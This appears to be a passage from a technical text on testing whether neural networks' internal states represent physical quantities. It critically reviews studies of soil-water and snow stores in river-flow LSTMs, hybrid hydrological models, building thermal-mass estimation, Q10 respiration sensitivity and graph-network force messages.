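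Finally, training the network several times from different random starts shows whether the result depends on one lucky run. But all the runs are tested on the same weather, so testing five networks on one year still provides only that year's 7 or so independent values.

### Reading a control table

The numbers below are invented. A linear probe predicts stored water in one catchment over five held-out years, and the researcher refits it for each row. For simplicity, the calendar average predicts every version of the store equally well.

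| What the probe reads, and what it predicts | R² | R² with the season removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, correct store (mean of five training runs, range 0.87 to 0.89) | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Past year's rain and temperature, correct store | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Trained network, neighbouring catchment's store | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Untrained network, correct store | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| No probe, average for the calendar date | 0.70 | 0.00 |
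| Trained network, store from one year earlier | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Trained network, whole years of the store swapped | 0.68 | −0.07 |

The score of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks that the network tracks soil water, because the date alone gives 0.70 and a weighted sum of past weather gives 0.85 without any network. Relative to that weighted sum, the network's skill score is (0.88 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0.2. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applies the same calculation to probes and their shuffled-label controls.

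The gap of 0.03 is not due to a lucky training run, since even the worst of the five runs scored 0.87. It could still be due to the weather in those particular years. With a = b = 0.98, five years contain only about 37 independent values, so comparing the two probes year by year is a useful check. If each probe were equally likely to have the smaller error in any given year, the network's probe would have it in at least four of the five years 19% of the time, and in all five 3% of the time.

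The untrained network scores 0.76, so training clearly matters. The two rows with the wrong years score about the same as the calendar, so the probe is using the actual weather and not just the season. The neighbour's 0.82 suggests that much of that weather signal is regional. The results support saying that the network's state predicts the store slightly better than a linear reading of the weather does, but not that the network has learned soil water.

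It would be equally wrong to conclude that the network has no store, because a weighted sum of past weather already gives 0.85 and even a perfect store could add only 0.15. The researcher needs days when that sum fails, such as during snowmelt or when the soil is full and extra rain runs off. If the inputs alone score 0.35 on those days and the network still scores 0.80, the network almost certainly computes something like the store. If the network also drops to 0.35, its original 0.88 came mostly from the weather record.

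## A complete case: water stores inside river-flow networks

Hydrologists have carried out most of this check on real rivers, using networks trained only on weather and flow data. The networks' internal memory closely tracks simulated soil water and snow. But the controls are incomplete, and later tests have found that similar networks respond to warm weather in physically implausible ways.

### A memory cell and a bucket

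An LSTM keeps its memory in *cells*, each of which holds one number. Every day the network updates each cell by the rule

c(t) = f(t) × c(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t)

Here g(t) is new information the network computes from the day's weather and its own previous output. A fraction i(t) of it enters the cell, and a fraction f(t) of the cell's old value stays. A third fraction, o(t), sets how much of the cell reaches the output. The network recalculates these fractions, called *gates*, every day.

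The bucket's equation has the same form when written as S(t+1) = (1 − k)S(t) + P(t), with 1 − k corresponding to f and the rain P(t) to i × g. De la Fuente, Ehsani and colleagues (2024) compare the two in *Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems* and describe the LSTM as analogous to a non-linear reservoir. However, they label S "water storage" and c "information storage", because temperature, radiation or soil type can enter a cell as easily as rain can. A cell can also be negative, and what leaves it doesn't have to go into the river or the air.

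De la Fuente and colleagues also report that many published LSTMs for river flow have 20 to 365 or more cells, while most simulators that treat a catchment as a single unit have two to six stores. Their redesigned LSTM needed fewer cells than the standard LSTM for similar accuracy, which suggests that many of the standard version's cells are redundant.

### Two American rivers, one cell at a time

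Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate 10-cell network for each of two US rivers, the snowy Clearwater and the snow-free Little River. Each network took a year of daily precipitation, solar radiation, vapour pressure, and minimum and maximum temperature, and predicted the flow on the last day of that year. In the test years, the NSE was 0.76 for the Clearwater and 0.72 for the Little River.

The reference was SAC-SMA + Snow-17, an established soil-water simulator coupled to a snow simulator. The researchers compared each cell with three of its stores:

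- the water held in the snowpack
- an upper soil zone, which controls the quick response to rain
- a lower zone, which represents groundwater and feeds the river in dry weather

Kratzert and colleagues calculated only correlations because they trusted the simulator only for trends. They plotted the average correlations stronger than 0.5 as ellipses, without giving numbers. Cells in the Clearwater network correlated with all three stores, and cells in the Little River network correlated with both soil zones. Kratzert and colleagues describe some of the correlations as particularly high. Most of the correlations were positive, and the negative ones were weaker.

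A correlation of 0.5 is easy to reach here. The two buckets compared earlier had a correlation of 0.94 just because they received the same rain, so almost any cell that accumulates rain would probably reach 0.5. Several cells in each network matched both the upper and the lower zone, as a general wetness signal would. The researchers took this duplication as a sign that the networks were larger than necessary.

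Unexpectedly, the lower zone matched the cells much better in the Little River than in the Clearwater, even though slow flow, mainly from groundwater, makes up only about 44% of the Little River's discharge, compared with 66% of the Clearwater's. Kratzert and colleagues could not explain this.

Their best evidence came from applying *integrated gradients* to the Clearwater cell with the highest correlation with snow, to see what filled and emptied it. This method changes the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the cell's response to each. The baseline was zero for every input, which represented average weather in the rescaled data. Precipitation raised the cell's value and solar radiation lowered it, but both had an effect only when temperatures were around or below freezing. The cell began to fill in October 1999 as temperatures dropped, and emptied as nighttime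 temperatures rose above 0 °C.

We would not expect a season counter to respond to precipitation only in freezing weather, so this response is much better evidence of a snow store than the correlation is. But it comes from one input sequence and one cell, which the researchers had picked because it matched the simulator's snow.

The same method, applied to the predicted flow, showed how many days of past weather influenced the prediction. For the Clearwater, this was 140 to 150 days during snowmelt, roughly back to the start of the snow season, and at most 20 days in late summer. The Little River network's predictions also depended on about 120 days of past weather in the wet season, so dependence on weather from months earlier does not by itself indicate snow.

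### One probe for 669 British catchments

Lees and colleagues extended the analysis from single cells to the whole memory, and from two rivers to 669. They trained one 64-cell network on all the catchments, with flow as the only target. The inputs were precipitation, temperature, potential evapotranspiration (how much water would evaporate if the supply were unlimited) and 21 fixed facts about each catchment, such as soil texture and land cover.

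They then fitted an elastic-net linear probe to each of the four soil layers in ERA5-Land, using the same weights for every catchment. As controls, they refitted the probes after pairing each catchment's soil moisture with another catchment's memory, and again after shifting the memory by 180 days. The table gives median correlations, with the square of the main result added.

| Soil depth | Main result, r | r² | Appendix, correct pairing | Another catchment's memory | Memory shifted 180 days |
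|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The paper's abstract reports these as "R² > 0.8", but they are correlations, and only the one for the 7–28 cm layer is above 0.8 when squared. The appendix gives higher scores than the main text for the correct pairing, without explaining why. For the deepest layer, the discrepancy is 0.07, almost half the 0.16 gap between the scores for the right and wrong catchments.

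Another catchment's memory still predicts the soil moisture well. In the top layer it explains about 52% of the variance, compared with 77% for the catchment's own memory, so roughly two thirds of the explained variance comes from weather and seasons that British catchments share, and the rest is specific to the catchment. This control may be slightly too strict, since Lees and colleagues point out that some neighbouring catchments share an ERA5-Land grid cell and therefore have identical reference values.

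The time shift is harder to interpret. Shifting by half a year pairs winter with summer, but the researchers refitted the probe afterwards, so its weights could have changed sign and recovered part of the yearly cycle. That may be why the scores stay well above zero. A whole-year shift would have avoided this problem.

Neither control compares the network with a probe applied directly to the weather data, or with an untrained network. The 0.90 therefore shows that soil moisture can be read from the network's memory, but not how much of that information the network learned to compute.

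The deepest layer has the lowest score. Lees and colleagues suggest that deep soil water is less closely related to flow, and so less useful for the network's predictions. The score may also be low because the network's input covers only one year. A store that starts empty and loses 0.5% of its water each day reaches only 84% of its final level after a year of steady rain, so a memory that starts from zero can't fully reproduce that level.

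### Training years and another reference

According to a table by Lees and colleagues, the main correlations are for the training period. For snow, they call 1998–2008 the test period in the text but the training dataset in a figure caption. They also chose the probe's penalty based on its performance on the training sample.

This probably matters little for soil moisture. Each probe has only 64 weights and a constant and must fit hundreds of catchments at once, so it can memorise little. It matters more for snow, because the snow probe used 33 catchments, mostly in the Grampians and the Pennines, which share much of their winter weather. Ten or so winters in two mountain areas provide few independent examples for fitting 64 weights.

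Lees and colleagues also fitted the probe to satellite estimates of surface soil moisture, smoothed over seven days, and the median correlation fell to 0.64. Part of the drop must come from the references, because the satellite product and ERA5-Land's top layer have a median correlation of only 0.50. The probe can be fitted to either product better than the two agree with each other, so it is hard to argue that a high score against one shows the network represents the true soil moisture. A signal that follows both is still more believable than one that follows only ERA5-Land.

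### The right timing at the wrong level

The linear probe follows the rise and fall of soil moisture but misses how wet each catchment is on average. Its predictions vary around the British mean, so they are too wet for dry catchments and too dry for wet ones. The 60 catchments with the largest errors of this kind were all wetter or drier than average.

Lees and colleagues attribute this to the probe's single constant for all of Britain, but that can't be the whole explanation. If one cell held the stored water in millimetres everywhere, a probe with a weight of 1 and a constant of 0 would get every catchment's average right. The failure suggests that the memory has no common linear scale for the amount of water, or that the penalty prevented the probe from using one.

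Giving the probe a label for each catchment removed most of the error, but the probe then learns 669 averages from ERA5-Land, and the network contributes nothing to them. The researchers also tried a non-linear probe with layers of 20 and 10 units. It captured the averages much better than the linear probe, and its correlations were "similar", though the paper gives no figures. The researchers conclude that the information about each catchment's level is in the memory.

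The non-linear probe could instead have learned to identify each catchment and output its average. With 64 inputs and one output, it has about 1,500 adjustable numbers, more than twice the number of catchments. The network also receives soil texture and climate as inputs, and its memory may retain enough of this information to distinguish the catchments. Testing the probe on catchments left out of its fit would help to separate these explanations. Lees and colleagues list predictions for unseen catchments as future work.

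### Why the snow probe found nothing at first

When the researchers fitted a snow probe to all 669 catchments, every weight was zero. They then fitted it only to the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow, and the median correlation was 0.84. The paper reports this as 84% of the variance explained, but a correlation of 0.84 corresponds to 71%.

They attribute the zero weights to the rarity of snow, and the arithmetic of the penalty supports this. Their probe minimises half the mean squared error plus the elastic-net penalty given earlier, with λ = 1 and α = 0.15. With these settings, all the weights are exactly zero unless at least one cell's covariance with the rescaled target exceeds λα = 0.15.

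Suppose a cell has a variance of 1 and the same average everywhere, and correlates at 0.6 with snow depth in the 33 snowy catchments. If the other 636 have no snow, the cell's covariance with snow over all the catchments is at most 0.6 × √(33/669), or about 0.13, which is too small for the probe to use the cell. So if the snow probe had the same settings as the soil probes, the first result is very weak evidence about the network, and a probe with a weaker penalty might have found the signal.

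Limiting the fit to snowy catchments creates a different problem, because the second probe was never fitted to places like Cornwall, where the snow store should stay empty. It could have learned a signal for cold weather or winter that tracks snow only in the mountains. Running it on the other 636 catchments would show whether it wrongly predicts snow there.

The two published controls cover only the soil layers. Snow needs them more, because the date alone predicts much of its yearly cycle. Cell 48, one of the two cells with the largest weights, does favour a snow signal. It barely changes in summer, as a snow store should, whereas a smooth seasonal cycle would keep changing.

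Lees and colleagues conclude that the network gets "the right results for physically plausible reasons". Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the network's memory contains a signal with roughly the timing of ERA5-Land's soil water, and that this signal is partly specific to each catchment. To call the signal a reason for the predicted flow, they would need evidence that the network uses it. They argue that training keeps only states that help to predict flow, but a probe can combine 64 cells in a way that the network's output never does.

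### A network that has to conserve water

An ordinary LSTM can create or lose water. PECAN, the model with fast and slow stores described in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, prevents this on a grid of four-kilometre cells. Rain and snow enter in physical units, and the model must divide them between storage, runoff and a "trash cell" for losses such as evaporation. A relaxed version can also add or remove water.

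The researchers trained both versions on flow at two gauges in the headwaters of the North Platte, a snow-dominated watershed of about 3,700 square kilometres in Colorado. At the outlet, the test NSE was 0.76 for the strict version, 0.81 for the relaxed version, and 0.78 for VIC, a white-box simulator.

The reference for soil moisture was SMAP Level 4, a NASA product that corrects a land-surface model with satellite measurements. PECAN's stores, averaged over the watershed, had correlations of up to 0.8 with SMAP over time. These correlations include the seasonal cycle, which is strong in a watershed with one large snowmelt each year, so 0.8 is less impressive than it would be for departures from the seasonal average.

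The maps agree much less well. SMAP shows the wettest soil in the southwest throughout the year, whereas PECAN stores most of its water along the western ridge and in the southeast. Some of the disagreement may come from SMAP, because its grid is coarser and its satellite measurements have little effect on the estimates when the ground is frozen or under snow.

VIC's soil moisture looks more like PECAN's than SMAP's does, but VIC and PECAN receive the same precipitation map, which gives the ridges the most water. A separate VIC product that uses different weather data also resembled PECAN more than SMAP did. This makes the shared map a less likely explanation for the resemblance, though it doesn't rule out an error in VIC itself.

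The snow results are worse. PECAN's trash cell was intended mainly for evaporation, but it has filled with winter snow. It removes the most water around February, while snow on the ground is still building toward its peak around April. In summer, when evaporation from the ridges is high, it removes almost nothing. The trash cell's monthly correlation with precipitation is above 0.9, while its relationship with VIC's evaporation is weak or negative.

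The strict version then runs short of water during the melt and underestimates the flow, especially in June. The relaxed version adds water in May and June to make up the shortage. That improves the predicted flow, but the added water replaces snow that the model should have kept since winter. Wang studies other mass-conserving networks and reaches the related conclusion that accurate predictions alone do not uniquely identify the physical stores.

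PECAN's training method helps to explain the error. The model starts each input sequence with empty stores, and in the strict version the sequences are 60 days long. On 1 June the stores therefore contain no water that fell before early April, so most of the winter's snow is missing however well the model has learned. For a sequence that ends in February, discarding snow gives the same flow as storing it, so training does little to favour a snow store. The relaxed version's sequences last 180 days, which reaches back to early December, but its snow store is no clearer, so a longer memory was evidently not enough without training that favoured storing snow.

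The researchers advise against assuming, without further validation, that PECAN's states directly represent physical variables. Their model conserves water by construction but still puts it in the wrong place, so confirming that the water balance closes does not replace checking each store.

### Good timing with the wrong response

More recent tests examine how a network's predicted flow responds when one input changes. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, says it is still unclear exactly how LSTMs achieve their impressive performance. He cites concerns about their *functional realism*, the degree to which a model's internal workings agree with defensible mechanisms of streamflow generation.

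*Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* measures this in 672 catchments in the United States and Canada where LSTMs predict flow well. The method extracts *impulse response functions*, which describe how a brief change in one input affects the flow over the following days. In more than 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the predicted flow even without rain, although warmth should normally dry the soil there and reduce the flow. In snowy catchments, the networks treated potential evapotranspiration as a cause of snowmelt, apparently as a stand-in for temperature.

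Some of these errors may come from inputs that move together. Suppose a network adds 2 units of flow for a warm spell and subtracts 3 for the higher potential evapotranspiration that comes with it. Predicted flow falls by 1 unit overall, which is the right direction, but it would rise in a test that raised temperature alone. Such a network could forecast well in familiar weather but would be unreliable if the usual relation between the two inputs changed. The researchers warn about forecasts under extreme weather and a shifting climate.

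*HydroTuring* found a different fault in its flood-forecasting LSTM. When the researchers added 120 mm of rain, daily runoff later fell 0.18 mm below its level in a run without the extra rain. This can't happen in the bucket, where past rain never has a negative weight. Turning snow into rain also changed the runoff by 8.4% of the rain, which exceeds the 5% limit.

The LSTM failed six of the 11 tests on which it could be scored. The five it passed included tests of whether runoff settles under constant weather and whether a wetter catchment produces more runoff. The trial used placeholder inputs that represented an average catchment, so some of the failures may reflect the unfamiliar inputs more than how the model behaves on a real river.

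The networks in the British study could share these faults and still produce high correlations. Suppose rain causes 90% of the variance in a soil store and temperature causes the other 10%, independently of the rain. A signal that gets the rain's effect exactly right and the temperature's effect exactly backwards still has a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the store. A probe study would report that as a good match, although the signal would rise in a heatwave while the soil dried out.

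## Hybrid models whose internal variables have physical names

A hybrid model combines physical equations with a network that supplies the parts nobody can measure or write down. Its stores are named variables, like LandWM's, so a researcher can compare them directly with a simulator's. But the network can adjust the equations, which makes their errors easy to miss.

### How a network can hide a wrong store

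The bucket becomes a hybrid model if a network supplies k, the fraction of the store that drains each day. The network takes the recent weather and fixed facts such as soil type as input, and outputs a k for each day within a range the designer allows. The bucket's equation uses that k to compute the day's flow and the water left in the store. Training compares only the computed flow with the gauge's measurements. Because the equation is differentiable, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each network weight would change the flow, and it adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

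This procedure never compares S with measurements of stored water, so the network can compensate for a wrong S by changing k. Suppose a catchment holds 100 mm and drains with a constant k of 0.05, but the hybrid's store starts at 200 mm. Setting k to 0.025 gives the correct initial flow of 5 mm. After ten dry days the catchment holds 59.9 mm and releases 2.99 mm, while the hybrid holds 159.9 mm and needs a k of 0.019 to match that flow. If the network gradually lowers k from 0.025 to 0.019 over those days, the flow is correct every day even though the store stays 100 mm too full.

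With a constant k, the dry spell would have exposed the error. Letting k vary from day to day removes that evidence.

### Sensible, minimal and absurd equations

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested how far a network can compensate for bad equations. They used an LSTM with 64 hidden values to set the daily parameters of three water models, trained each combination on British river flow, and tested it on 1998–2008 data from 669 catchments.

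The sensible model, SHM, is a simplified version of a widely used hydrological simulator. It has five stores, including snow and soil water, and eight parameters. The minimal model is a single bucket with two parameters, one for drainage and one that scales evaporation. The third model, NonSense, is deliberately implausible. Rain and snowmelt go straight into the slow groundwater store, then into a faster store, and reach the soil just before they enter the river.

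| Equations | Flow NSE, fixed parameters | Flow NSE, network sets the parameters | Hybrid's soil store, correlation with ERA5-Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | – |

All values are medians over catchments. Combined with the network, the absurd model predicted flow better than the sensible model with fixed parameters in 60% of the catchments. The single-bucket model, which has no snow store, nearly matched the LSTM. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore advise against using flow accuracy to decide which equations in such a hybrid are right.

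The soil-moisture comparison also shows little difference between the models. NonSense's correlation is within 0.01 of SHM's, and the researchers attribute this to the rain and evaporation data that drive every model. They reported the ERA5-Land layer between 28 and 100 cm because it gave the highest correlations, which slightly inflates all the scores.

Without the network, SHM's soil-water store had a median correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land. Adding the network improved the flow predictions considerably but left this agreement unchanged. The hybrid's store had a correlation of 0.96 with the ordinary SHM's store, so the network kept it behaving much as it does in SHM alone. This counts in the hybrid's favour, but it can't show that SHM is right about the soil.

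The probe of Lees and colleagues reached 0.90, but it had to be trained on ERA5-Land soil-moisture data, while the hybrid's store needed none. The hybrid didn't predict flow better than the LSTM, so Acuña Espinoza and colleagues see its remaining advantage as direct access to variables it wasn't trained to predict.

The parameters show where the compensation happens. In SHM, the water that leaves the soil is

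outflow = inflow × (store/capacity)^β

With 100 mm in the store, a capacity of 200 mm and β = 2, a quarter of the incoming water passes through. If the network raises the capacity to 250 mm, only 16% does. A real soil's capacity doesn't change like this from one day to the next. In one catchment, the network raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, and most of the parameters fluctuated rapidly. In another, the improvement was a quarter as large, and several parameters followed the seasons more smoothly.

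The equations did constrain the network in one respect. The SHM hybrid had an NSE below zero in 44 catchments, compared with 3 for the LSTM, and 37 of the 44 were also the worst catchments for SHM alone. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect that errors in the weather data are the cause. A model that conserves water can't add water to correct for a rain record that is too low, as an LSTM can. Poor flow predictions from a hybrid may therefore indicate an input error that an LSTM would have compensated for.

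### Measuring the compensation

If the equations were perfect, the network could set each parameter once and leave it alone. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, turned this idea into a measure. They record how widely the network's values vary over time and calculate the *entropy* of their distribution:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of the values x. If a parameter is spread evenly over a range of width w, its entropy is log w. When the full range is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a parameter that uses all of it has an entropy of 0, one that stays within a hundredth of it has an entropy of −4.6, and a constant one has an entropy of minus infinity. Lower entropy means less variation. The unit is the *nat* because the logarithm is natural.

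The researchers first tried the measure on flow they had simulated. Their true model was a single store with flow S^β/k, where β = 1.2 and k = 24, and it scaled evaporation by a factor of 0.8. They ran this model on rain and evaporation data from five British catchments and trained several hybrids on the resulting flow.

When the hybrid had the true equations, the network held all three parameters almost constant at the correct values. When the equations had an unnecessary threshold below which no water drains, the network set the threshold to zero and found the true values of the other parameters. When the equations had a store of the wrong form, or two stores instead of one, the network varied the parameters strongly, slowing the drainage in low flow and speeding it up in high flow. All these hybrids reproduced the flow almost perfectly.

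Comparing the entropy of the parameters is unfair when models have different numbers of them, because an extra parameter that barely varies lowers the total. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden values, with the same number of hidden values in every model, and used an LSTM without equations as the baseline. If a hybrid has lower entropy than the baseline, its equations make the network's task easier, while higher entropy suggests that they make it harder.

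On 671 British catchments, the results were unfavourable to the equations.

| Model | Median entropy of the hidden values (nats) |
|---|---|
| LSTM alone | −151.2 |
| NonSense hybrid | −128.2 |
| SHM hybrid | −113.1 |
| Single-bucket hybrid | −111.0 |

The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of the catchments, and the SHM hybrid had the lowest in only 8. The gap of 38 nats between the LSTM and the SHM hybrid is equivalent to each of the 64 hidden values varying over a range about 1.8 times as wide. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of these hybrids comes mainly from the data-driven part.

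When the researchers let the network vary only β in SHM and fixed the other seven parameters, its entropy was higher than with all eight free. This makes it less likely that having to set eight parameters, rather than output only flow, fully explains why the network varies more. A stronger objection is that the models were not equally accurate on the real rivers, although the simulated examples had been compared at equal accuracy. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

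Low entropy doesn't mean that the network respects the equations, as the NonSense hybrid shows. In a catchment where it had the lowest entropy of all the models, its three stores, arranged in an absurd order, behaved roughly like one store with a delay. The groundwater store stayed nearly constant, so rain effectively passed straight through it. The network also made the soil's capacity follow the amount of water in the soil, so the soil was always about full and any new water overflowed into the river.

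The SHM hybrid in the same catchment also left its groundwater store unused, yet its flow stayed close to that of ordinary SHM. Someone who looked only at the flow would have thought the hybrid was using SHM as designed. A store that a network has bypassed in this way no longer represents the quantity it is named after, so plots of the parameters and stores over time belong in any report on a hybrid model.

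### The hidden temperature of a building

A simulation can supply exact values for a hidden quantity that would be hard to measure in a real building. *Physics Informed Neural Networks for Control Oriented Thermal Modeling of Buildings* (Gokhale, Claessens and Develder, 2021) estimates the temperature of a building's *thermal mass*, the walls and furniture that absorb heat and release it slowly. A thermostat measures the temperature of the room's air, not of its thermal mass.

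Their simulator treats the building as two connected heat stores. The temperature of the room air changes according to

dT_r/dt = −a₁T_r + a₂T_m + bu + cT_a

where T_r is the room temperature, T_m the temperature of the thermal mass, T_a the temperature outside and u the heating power. The coefficients a₁, a₂, b and c depend on the building. A second equation describes how the thermal mass exchanges heat with the room.

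In this design the equation is part of the training loss and not a layer that computes the output. The network predicts the room temperature, the heating power and T_m. Rearranging the equation gives the value that T_m should have:

T_m = (dT_r/dt + a₁T_r − bu − cT_a)/a₂

Training penalises the difference between this value and the network's own estimate, as well as errors in the room temperature and power. Such a network is called *physics-informed*, and it can violate the equation if doing so reduces the rest of the loss.

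Gokhale and colleagues simulated 120 days of half-hourly data for training and five more days for testing. Their PhysReg network outputs the hidden temperature and the room temperature separately, while PhysNet uses its estimate of the hidden temperature to predict the room temperature.

| Network | Mean absolute error, room | Mean absolute error, thermal mass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.209 °C | 1.413 °C |
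| PhysReg | 0.197 °C | 0.385 °C |
| PhysNet | 0.226 °C | 0.436 °C |

The three networks predict the room temperature about equally well, but their errors for the hidden temperature range from 0.385 to 1.413 °C. Even in the physics-informed networks, the error for the hidden temperature is about twice the error for the observed one. The comparison with the ordinary network is weak evidence for the method because nothing in that network's training constrained its hidden output. A slow running average of the room temperature would have been a stronger baseline.

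The test is also easy because the network's loss and the simulator use the same equations, and the simulation leaves out sunlight and heat from people and appliances. Training could also get the scale of T_m wrong, because it adjusts the coefficients and the room equation contains T_m only in the product a₂T_m. Doubling a₂ and halving T_m would leave the room forecast unchanged. The researchers start the coefficients at values from the building's energy certificate, which should help keep T_m on the right scale, but if the certificate is poor, the model could still forecast the room temperature well while getting the wall temperature wrong.

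PhysReg has the smaller error in its hidden estimate even though its room prediction doesn't use that estimate, so it is an example of a quantity that matches without being used.

Gokhale and colleagues had no measurements of the thermal-mass temperature in a real cold store, so they could only call their estimates of it plausible. When training data were scarce, the two physics-informed networks predicted the room temperature over twelve hours better than the ordinary network did. With more than 90 days of data, all three performed similarly, so forecast accuracy could no longer help identify a network with a better estimate of the thermal-mass temperature.

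### Recovering a known temperature sensitivity

A learned parameter can be just as hard to pin down as a store. Plants and soil organisms release carbon dioxide through respiration, and they release more when it is warmer. Ecologists summarise this by *Q₁₀*, the factor by which respiration rises when the temperature rises by 10 °C. Researchers now use hybrid models to estimate it at many measuring sites, and a talk at JuliaCon (2026) presented results from hundreds of them. A common equation is

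R = R_b × Q₁₀^((T − T_ref)/10)

where R is respiration, T is air temperature, T_ref is a fixed reference temperature, and R_b is the base respiration, which depends on conditions such as the season. In the hybrid version, a network computes R_b while training also adjusts Q₁₀.

The difficulty arises if the network also receives the temperature. Suppose the true R_b is 3 units, Q₁₀ is 1.5 and T_ref is 15 °C. Respiration is then 2 units at 5 °C and 4.5 at 25 °C. A model with a Q₁₀ of 2.2 gives the same values if its network lowers R_b from 4.4 at 5 °C to about 2.05 at 25 °C. No number of respiration measurements can distinguish the two models.

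Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, measured how serious the problem is. They combined real air temperatures from Neustift in Austria with simulated respiration with a true Q₁₀ of 1.5, and trained hybrids on 100 datasets at each of several sizes. When the network for R_b received the temperature, the average Q₁₀ estimate was between 2.1 and 2.3 at every size, and the spread hardly shrank as the data grew. Without the temperature as an input to that network, the estimates approached 1.5.

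The wrong estimates fell within a limited range, so they could be mistaken for a real finding. Cohrs and colleagues explain that the range depended on the starting value of Q₁₀, the network's built-in tendencies and the first few training steps. Similar estimates from several training runs of a hybrid model are therefore poor evidence that the parameter is right.

*Double machine learning*, a method from econometrics, estimates Q₁₀ separately from the rest of the model. Taking logarithms turns the respiration equation into a sum:

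log R = log R_b + log Q₁₀ × (T − T_ref)/10

The method trains two models to predict log R and the temperature term from the season. It then subtracts both predictions from the data and fits a straight line through what remains, whose slope is log Q₁₀. For example, if nights that are 5 °C warmer than the season predicts have 22% more respiration than expected, the slope is log(1.22)/0.5, or about 0.4, which gives a Q₁₀ of about 1.5. The method fits the seasonal models and the line on different data so that overfitting does not bias the slope.

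As the dataset grew, the Q₁₀ estimate from double machine learning approached the true value faster than the estimate from ordinary training. Double machine learning was also less sensitive to *regularisation*, the restrictions that stop a network from fitting noise, and gave nearly the same results with and without dropout. With dropout, ordinary training substantially overestimated Q₁₀ on small datasets, even when the network for R_b did not receive temperature as an input. This happened because the restricted network did not capture the whole seasonal pattern, and a higher Q₁₀ made up for part of it.

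The assumption that base respiration (R_b) does not depend directly on temperature is what removes the equifinality, though, and ordinary training also found the right answer under that assumption. If base respiration in a real forest responds directly to temperature, double machine learning will include that response in its estimate of Q₁₀. The method also requires data on everything that affects both temperature and respiration.

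On real night-time measurements from Neustift, the Q₁₀ estimated by ordinary training depended strongly on whether temperature was an input to R_b. It was about 1.3 without temperature and 2.8 with it, while double machine learning gave about 1.41. Earlier research had found about 1.41 ± 0.1, which supports the lower values, but it had also corrected for the season, so the agreement is partly due to similar assumptions.

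Testing at temperatures missing from training can also expose the compensation. *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (2025) leaves the hottest fifth of the data out of the training set. A network that has learned a false temperature pattern in R_b must extend that pattern correctly into the hotter range to keep predicting respiration correctly, and nothing in its training ensures that it will.

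### More measurements, and limits on the learned part

Additional measurements can rule out some wrong combinations of values. *Hybrid Modeling of Evapotranspiration* estimates two resistances that together control evaporation from vegetation, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. The researchers tried using theory to restrict one resistance, and separately tried training the model to predict both evaporation and the heat that warms the air.

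Training a model on many kinds of measurements can still leave the absolute size of an internal variable undetermined. In *H2MV (v1.0)*, Baghirov, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a global water model on evaporation, runoff, snow, vegetation and changes in total water storage. They trained ten versions from different random starts and on different parts of the data to look for equifinality. The versions produced similar changes in total storage over time but different average amounts of water in the soil. The storage data record departures from an average, so adding the same amount of water to every month would leave them unchanged.

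Cohrs and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separated an ecosystem's net carbon dioxide exchange with the air into photosynthesis and respiration. Across 36 sites, their model and an earlier hybrid agreed closely on net exchange (median R² of 0.94) and photosynthesis (0.95), but less on respiration (0.63). They attribute the weaker agreement partly to their simple method of estimating respiration. There were no direct measurements of either separate flux to show which model was closer.

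LandWM shows that a named variable can still track the true quantity when the model's built-in equations are considerably wrong. Li and colleagues generated new synthetic satellite signals with equations outside the family built into their model. This changed one type of signal by 6.4 and 13.6 K in its two channels, compared with random noise of 1.5 K. The correlation between the named store and the true soil water fell only from 0.83 to 0.81, but the model's overestimate of the effect of rain on soil water rose from 8% to 25%.

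LandWM's design probably helps explain why the store kept its meaning. Its learned correction to the satellite equations can't exceed 2 K for one sensor and 1 decibel for the other, so the named store has to account for most of the signal. The single-bucket river hybrid, by contrast, lets its network drain anything from 0.2% to all of the store in a day, so the network can produce the right flow from almost any amount of water.

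## Models trained on simulated worlds: forces, orbits and object states

A simulator gives exact reference values, so any mismatch comes from the trained model or from the method of comparison. Researchers still disagree about which of these caused the mismatch in the best-known case, a network trained on planetary orbits. An older study of simulated particles had a clearer result because it was obvious which part of its network would represent forces.

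### Forces between simulated particles

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, simulated groups of four or eight particles that interact through gravity, electric charge or springs, and trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration. For every pair of particles, a graph network computes a *message*, a list of numbers that depends on the properties of both. It adds up the messages that a particle receives, and a second component turns the sum into an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics similarly adds up the forces that the other particles exert on a particle and divides the sum by its mass. But training compares only the predicted accelerations with the simulator's, so the messages don't have to be forces.

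A network that predicts perfectly may still mix the force's components in its messages, as with the western and eastern water stores earlier. Suppose forces of (3, 1) and (1, 2) act on a particle, and each message holds the sum and difference of one force's components. The messages are (4, 2) and (3, −1), which add up to (7, 1). Half the sum and half the difference of 7 and 1 give the correct net force, (4, 3).

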